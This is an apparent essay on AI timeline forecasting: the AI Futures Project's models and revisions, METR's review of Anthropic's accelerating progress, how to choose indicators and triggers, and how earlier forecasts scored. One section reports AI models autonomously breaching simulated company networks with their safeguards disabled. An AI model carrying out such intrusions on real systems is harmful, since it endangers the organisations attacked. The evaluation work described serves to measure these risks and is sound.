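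The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Uplift from AI assistance was only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and revenue does reflect real use. I think the objection is still a good one, because uplift is what makes progress accelerate in AI 2027. A world with the predicted revenue but almost no uplift would be on a different path, rather than the same path at a slower pace.

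### The model and its parameters

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model did, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

The model simulates the growth of effective compute, which speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. Predicting when an automated coder will arrive also requires an estimate of how much effective compute one would take. The first version based this estimate on time horizons alone, which required assumptions about how long a horizon an automated coder needs and how the trend will reach that length.

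Critics have objected since 2025 that the team picks such curves and parameters by hand. The April 2026 revision shows how much the forecast depends on these choices. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and grows exponentially, and a working year has 2,000 hours, it reaches the required length in October 2031 under the old values and September 2029 under the new ones. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028, earlier than either date, presumably in large part because the model allows growth to become faster than exponential.

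There was good evidence for the change in doubling time, including METR's new task set and three newly tested models. The change from three years to one was based on an impression of a single model. This second change accounts for six to nine months of the difference, depending on the doubling time used.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede much of the criticism. They call the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC), and different views on how sharply the curve should bend lead to vastly different dates. They therefore added two more ways of estimating when AC will arrive.

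| Method | What the authors have to estimate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The horizon an automated coder needs | Easiest to measure | Possibly no finite horizon is long enough |
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up software engineers now, and how fast that is growing | The level that corresponds to AC is clearer | Much of the evidence is employees' own estimates |
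| Revenue | The leading AI company's annualised revenue when AC arrives | Reflects what customers pay for | Also depends on profit margins and how much compute serves customers |

For the revenue method, the authors fit an exponential curve to past data, in which revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They run the model separately with each method, then combine the results in a linear pool using each author's own weights, with the most weight on uplift.

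### Working through the uplift model

The August update also includes a much simpler model with only three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes exponential growth in the part above 1:

U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is the present uplift and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. U − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

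The evidence for the five-month doubling time is mixed. The value of U reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so U − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey followed an unusually capable model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both suspected slower growth. If employees always exaggerate U − 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the starting point is too high.

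The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time. All of the alternatives come from figures that the authors discuss.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x (the Anthropic survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
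| AC needs 32x (the full model's median) | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about the uplift required for AC matters least here, which supports the authors' case for preferring uplift to time horizons. The biggest uncertainty is how much AI helps today. Estimates in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four, though this should be easier to find out than anything about 2030.

### Three people and one model

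The authors' final forecasts in August 2026 gave these dates for the automated coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Lifland's 80% interval spans 43 years and Kokotajlo's just over three, although they used the same model and discussed the same evidence. They disagree far more about how late the automated coder could arrive than about how soon.

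Some of the difference comes from how they adjusted the model's output, as the longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. Lifland had done the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when the team's model gave December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, but Halstead cut this to 60% because it seemed overconfident.

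Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident, because all three methods of estimating when AC would arrive gave nearly the same date. Slowing the AI 2027 scenario to 75% of its pace also gave a similar date. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because time horizons, uplift and revenue each set one input to the same simulation, and Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all of them. He did so before seeing the results, which helps, but the methods could still share an error in how the model treats compute or research.

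All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who thinks governments or companies may slow it down should use later dates. If they do slow it down, nobody will be able to score the original forecasts properly.

### The surprise of November 2026

In November, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's.

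The error was in the part of the forecast that the team had revised down in December 2025, the effect of AI on research before full coding automation. The new estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the closely related figure for uplift had been far behind AI 2027.

The authors responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their model. Some of these use "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running.

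| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

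A toy model by Tom Davidson also pointed to 2027, on the assumption that AI research can keep accelerating without more chips. After weighing all this, every author thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

To filter the model, the authors ran it many times with its equations and parameter distributions unchanged, and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 40 in 1,000 runs would have reached that level. The runs they kept usually start with better research taste, about equal to that of a median human researcher, and then accelerate further. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 led to later dates, because it removed runs in which AI's contribution was growing even faster.

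Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that one trusts, but an event that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and gave the other 10% to an alternative in which a speed-up of 1.7x or more had a 40% chance. Observing such a speed-up would reduce the forecaster's confidence in the model to 47% (0.036 out of 0.076). Filtering cannot represent that loss of confidence, because every remaining run comes from the same model.

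The filter also makes the 1.7x look much more certain than it is. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, AI's share would be between about 1.2x and 2.4x, and a true value near the bottom of that range would have been far less surprising. METR also studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

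The authors looked for the cause of their error in the model's parameters and structure. One of the main causes they suspect concerns coding shortly before full automation, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Halstead had named some possible weaknesses in August. The model's input data dated from the previous December, and the team was not tracking research taste, although early results from one evaluation suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on some tasks.

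### How far a range should move in three months

In a comment on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader asked how much the estimates change with each new piece of data. Good calibration limits how often large changes should happen. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster's 10% estimates should rise to 50% at most one time in five. If the forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, about ten should happen. If the forecaster later raised more than 20 of those events to 50%, more than ten would be expected to happen.

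In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Three months later, Lifland thought that SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The April and August revisions had also moved the dates earlier, though by less. One jump would not prove bad calibration, especially after news as major as METR's report, but a run of changes in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were slow to reflect the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about people who needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

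### Other explanations for the speed-up

If something other than AI assistance caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, the filtered model is matching the wrong number. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that an increase in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments was part of the cause. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and a model of Greenblatt's implies that doubling experimental compute relative to trend would speed up progress by 1.24x. That would explain about 30% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of 1.6 for everything else, so the doubling would not be enough by itself to justify keeping the August forecast.

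Tadepalli's other, more damaging argument is that in the same model, AI would have to make researchers about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.6x, because experiments still need computing power. Tadepalli calculates that a company with such researchers would rather fire 98% of them than give up frontier AI, which seems implausible. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3x. The full effect should be larger, because the comparison is with an older model rather than no AI, but it could still be well short of sevenfold.

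Putting both figures into the three-parameter model shows what is at stake. With Kokotajlo's other values and a start in November 2026, a present uplift of 7x gives an automated coder in July 2027, and 1.3x gives May 2029. (This treats the uplift for research in general as if it were the uplift for coding.)

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In that case, we should expect a faster but steady pace from now on, with no feedback loop. The forecast's straight-line extrapolation of research taste partly answers this, because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives a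 date in 2027.

Naam also compared AI 2027 with companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 114 times as long as those on Google's. Impossible tasks may inflate these ratios, but the ratios are still a reason to prefer uplift as a measure, provided someone measures it without relying on employees' impressions.

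### From automated research to superintelligence

METR's evidence concerns AI research, and Tadepalli points out that it can't show whether automating AI research would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything else. Outperforming them might require data from other fields, which AI systems would have to collect.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the November model that separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at a larger scale, which AI systems can practise because they get a clear answer. The other is judging whether the thing being measured has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both kinds improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as the AI Futures authors assume for research taste, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second kind improves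 by only half a standard deviation, it arrives in February 2029. Nobody has good data on that rate, and it moves the date by 20 months.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much slower transition. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Kokotajlo, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect this loop to continue through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo replies that companies seem close to automating AI research, and he thinks they are slightly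 more likely than not to do it in 2027. He also expects that present weaknesses, such as needing too much data, will probably disappear once progress accelerates.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Suppose his figure is 55% and someone starts out trusting both forecasters equally. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, that person should raise their trust in Erdil's forecast only to 64%, since Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo 45%. If the explosion does happen, their trust in Kokotajlo's forecast should rise to 73%.

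## Early indicators and triggers

After METR published its November 2026 finding about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project had to work out what it meant. Forecasters can do part of that work beforehand by choosing early indicators, which are observations that would shift belief towards one future before its main effects arrive. They can also set triggers, which are levels of an indicator at which someone must review a plan or act. Planners can postpone some expensive decisions if the forecast range for 2030 is likely to narrow before they have to decide, although an indicator doesn't make today's range more accurate.

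### Signposts and canaries

The use of early indicators comes partly from assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for any that are load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (events could plausibly make them fail while the plan is in use). For each, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption weakening. For example, a ministry with a ten-year retraining programme assumes that AI won't do most of the jobs it is training people for before the programme ends. The signpost might be the first time a large employer stops hiring for one of those jobs.

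In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to find early warning signs for AI, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. Experts list milestones and draw an arrow from each one to the later capabilities it would help to bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would bring many other capabilities closer. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with harmful effects of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

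Their maps resemble Gruetzemacher's but are used to choose which developments to watch, not to predict when they will happen. A canary can fail if the experts leave out a route to a capability. Suppose they agree that AI needs a new kind of memory before it can manage long projects, and developers then get the same result by giving existing systems better notes. AI would be managing long projects before the canary gave any warning.

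### Choosing what to watch

An indicator is useful only if it would probably look different in different futures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the growth rate of the total would rise as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew faster than before. For example, if one company starts with a tenth of the revenue and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows 3.5-fold, total growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third. Rising growth in total revenue is therefore weak evidence of faster AI progress.

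The indicator must also be available early enough to act on, and precise enough to show whether a trigger has been reached. National productivity statistics might not show a change until years after companies have reorganised around AI. Time horizons are available much sooner, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to say with confidence whether the model had passed a ten-hour trigger. Cotra notes that this was partly because the human completion times for the longest tasks were more often guesses.

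An indicator should be hard to game. Once a score has consequences, companies have a reason to train for the test, or to stay below a level that would put them at a disadvantage. Private test questions help with the first problem but not the second.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes two futures. It is the probability of the observation in one future divided by its probability in the other. Multiplying it by the odds that a forecaster gave the two futures beforehand gives the new odds:

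new odds = old odds × P(observation | future A) / P(observation | future B)

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They show a forecaster who considers three futures and watches for one observation.

| | Slowing | Continuing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the observation in that future | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| The two multiplied | 1.5% | 10% | 14% |
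| Probability if it happens | 6% | 39% | 55% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 38% | 54% | 8% |

As with the LEAP scenarios, dividing each product by their total (25.5%) gives the new probabilities. The likelihood ratio for acceleration is 3.5 against continued progress and 14 against a slowdown. If the observation doesn't happen by its deadline, the probability of acceleration falls to 8%.

Gaming weakens an indicator by making the observation more likely in every future. Suppose that when the result would not otherwise have occurred, there is a 30% chance that a company produces it by training for the test. The three chances in the second row then rise to 34%, 44% and 79%, and the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.8. The observation now raises the probability of acceleration only to 33%.

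Several indicators can provide stronger evidence than one. But if they move together for a shared reason, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same evidence twice, as it does with clusters of forecasting questions.

### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues give two tables of things to watch. The first rates common signals by how robust they are. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, capital investment and the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, under which models improve regularly with more computing power and data. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects get a low rating.

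Sarma and colleagues note that these ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A robust signal can have a likelihood ratio close to one. For example, if investment has a 90% chance of continuing to grow under steady AI progress and a 95% chance under accelerating progress, seeing it grow hardly helps to distinguish the two. Shifts in forecasts are also less independent than their rating suggests, because so many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons.

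Their second table is more useful for distinguishing futures, because it ties each indicator to a question that forecasters disagree about.

| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorised answers don't help with | Are current methods enough for general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does, and its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
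| Economic utility | Productivity at different skill levels, adoption beyond pilot projects, national statistics | How long is the lag between ability and economic change? |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether ability keeps rising with it | Are returns diminishing? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Can AI carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them? |

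The table also gives the status of each area in early 2026, and parts of it went out of date within months. It puts the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, but models had reached 94% by September. It also lists their ability to carry out complex operations in sensitive areas by themselves as limited, which was no longer true of cyberattacks by December.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or if AI largely automates more than half of AI research.

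The first trigger needs a test and a success rate. If "multiweek" means two 40-hour weeks, and a 50% success rate on METR's tasks is enough, models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80 by about May 2027 at the current doubling time. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take until October 2027. The 50% horizon seems to be about a tenth as long on OpenAI's own research tasks. If that ratio stays constant, a trigger based on those tasks would come a year later at the current doubling time.

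The second trigger depends on how a company measures the share of work done by AI. A thousand small tasks may matter less than deciding which experiment to run. If the share refers to working time, a rough estimate of its effect is possible. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), which is two when s is 50%.

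According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than that. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software improvement speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speed-up, so they have to work four to nine times as fast. By the formula above, that requires AI to do 75% to 89% of the work, so a trigger at 50% should come before a doubling. How long before depends on how fast AI's share grows.

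### False alarms and lead time

Setting a trigger low gives people more time to respond but produces more false alarms. The next table shows this for an invented case. An agency estimates the pace of AI progress every quarter, with a standard error of 0.4 doublings. The pace never changes in a steady future and doubles smoothly over a year in an accelerating one.

| Trigger | False alarm within a year, if progress is steady | Time until the pace really reaches the trigger, if it accelerates |
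|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old pace | 61% | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 26% | 7 months |
| 2 times | 2% | 12 months |

The agency can't choose a level that is good on both counts, though more precise measurements would improve the results in all three rows. But it can use different levels for different responses. A false alarm at 1.25 times is tolerable if it only starts an outside review, while the agency might reserve 2 times for restrictions that would do more harm if imposed by mistake.

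The cost of a response also determines whether an indicator could change the decision. Suppose a measure would prevent £10 billion of damage if progress accelerates and do nothing otherwise. If it costs £1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of acceleration is above 10%. The forecaster in the earlier example starts at 20%, so there is no reason to wait for the indicator. If the measure costs £4 billion, the threshold is 40%, and the observation would change the decision by raising the probability from 20% to 55%.

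Sarma and colleagues would introduce security measures when AI systems demonstrate certain capabilities, and support for workers when job losses are observed. But they point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. A government therefore needs an earlier trigger for setting them up than for putting them into effect.

There are good reasons not to let the indicators set off a fixed response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and many tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what crossing one means. But without any commitment, an official can always find a reason to wait. A trigger that only requires a review by a fixed date avoids most of the problem with thresholds and some of the delay.

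### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began studying the automation of AI research from inside a frontier company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with no payment except free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and relied on the company's records of them.

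Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. METR gives several ranges around these figures:

- The 95% interval for the index is 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score.
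- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit about equally well.
- Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.
- The range of 1.3 to 3 times around METR's overall judgement has no stated probability.

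The strength of the evidence depends greatly on which uncertainty range a forecaster uses. Suppose the pace has either stayed the same or doubled, and measurement errors are normal on a logarithmic scale. If the 95% interval covered all the uncertainty, a reading of 1.9 would be about 3,000 times as likely after a doubling as with no change. With a wider uncertainty, such as an 80% interval of 1.3 to 3, it would be only about 7 times as likely. A forecaster who initially gave a doubling a 20% chance should raise that to 99.9% in the first case, but only to about 63% in the second.

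The redacted evidence might help choose between those answers, but readers can't use it. Anthropic told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered but not what they covered. It said readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

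Some of the public evidence is easy to misread. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa contrasts it with the much smaller gain in overall progress, though the two figures don't conflict. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about ten times for researchers after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, but considers much higher or lower values plausible.

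### How late the warning came

The faster trend began around October 2025, about a year before METR published its estimate of it. Outsiders had less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. Scores for unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. They also appear earlier, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before the public hears of it, and may never release it.

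Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred from company figures published for the second quarter of 2026 that AI was more than doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Anthropic had also set its own trigger in its safety policy. The company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the old pace in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's statements changed.

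| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | A filing for its planned share sale warns that it may recognise a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model doesn't meet the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain |
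| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met it, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. The August statement is more troubling. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version of that report implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was therefore true, but the method is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

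If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late, during which it would have made about as much progress as it used to make in eight. Allowing the company to act on expectations should help, because benchmark scores appear only after the research behind them has been done. But outsiders then have to trust forecasts they can't examine. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

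The same company collects most of the data, decides whether it has reached the threshold and pays for the response. That response includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and doing more ambitious security research. An outside evaluator makes it harder for the company to bias the decision. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. But METR can do such reviews only where a company gives it access. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest shared measurement standards, because a company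 that publishes such figures when others don't may help its competitors or attract regulators.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a sensitive capability directly by building simulated company networks and letting AI models attack them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on its hardest network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

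GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network and these conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test is therefore good evidence of a large rise in ability, but much weaker evidence about attacks on a well-defended company.

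Evaluators did not have clear warning throughout the eight months between the two results. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*), and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next, results on this network went from no successes to success on every attempt, so a trigger set at a 30% success rate, for example, would have given no lead time. Recording how far each failed attack got could give an earlier indication. Evaluators also need to start building the next test well before models saturate the current one.

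*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. An organisation that needs a year to replace vulnerable systems would have been too late even if it had started in April. To be ready by December, it would have had to start before any model had completed even the easier attack, based on a forecast or partial successes.

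AISI depends less on company data than METR did at Anthropic, because it designs the tests, runs them and publishes the results itself. It still presumably needs developers to supply versions of their models without safeguards, and it can't test a model it doesn't know about. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI. An Anthropic model was the first to beat the small network, so an Anthropic model may have been able to beat the hardest network before December. If so, the real gap was shorter than eight months.

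## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The AI Security Institute was surprised by how quickly models beat Zero Energy, and most people who forecast AI progress have been similarly surprised. Forecasts that have come due since 2021 were more often too slow than too fast, although several were close. Even a good forecaster's median is too low about half the time, so to judge whether forecasters' ranges deserved trust, we also need to know how often outcomes fell outside them.

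### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects up to postgraduate level, they expected 57%, but the best score reached 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to images altered to fool AI systems improved somewhat more slowly.

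Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which probably made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt also paid another group, Samotsvety, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score on MATH would pass 50.3% by 2026, four years after that score was actually reached. Luck also played a part, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. A deadline one day earlier would have made the error much smaller.

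The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low, even though the other forecasters' results show that it was possible to forecast that year.

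### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

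| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the full set was about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That gap would be hard to explain as bad luck for the superforecasters. But all four results came from improvements in language models. If they count as one surprise instead of four, the ratio is only about 3 (the fourth root of 65), which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

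Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. In climate technology, both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress, and the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so some of their success on AI may have come from general optimism about technology.

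The pooled forecast, the median of the participants' forecasts, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, and the pooled forecast did not clearly beat the trend rule. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The result supports using trend extrapolation as a default, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

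### The AI Digest survey for 2025

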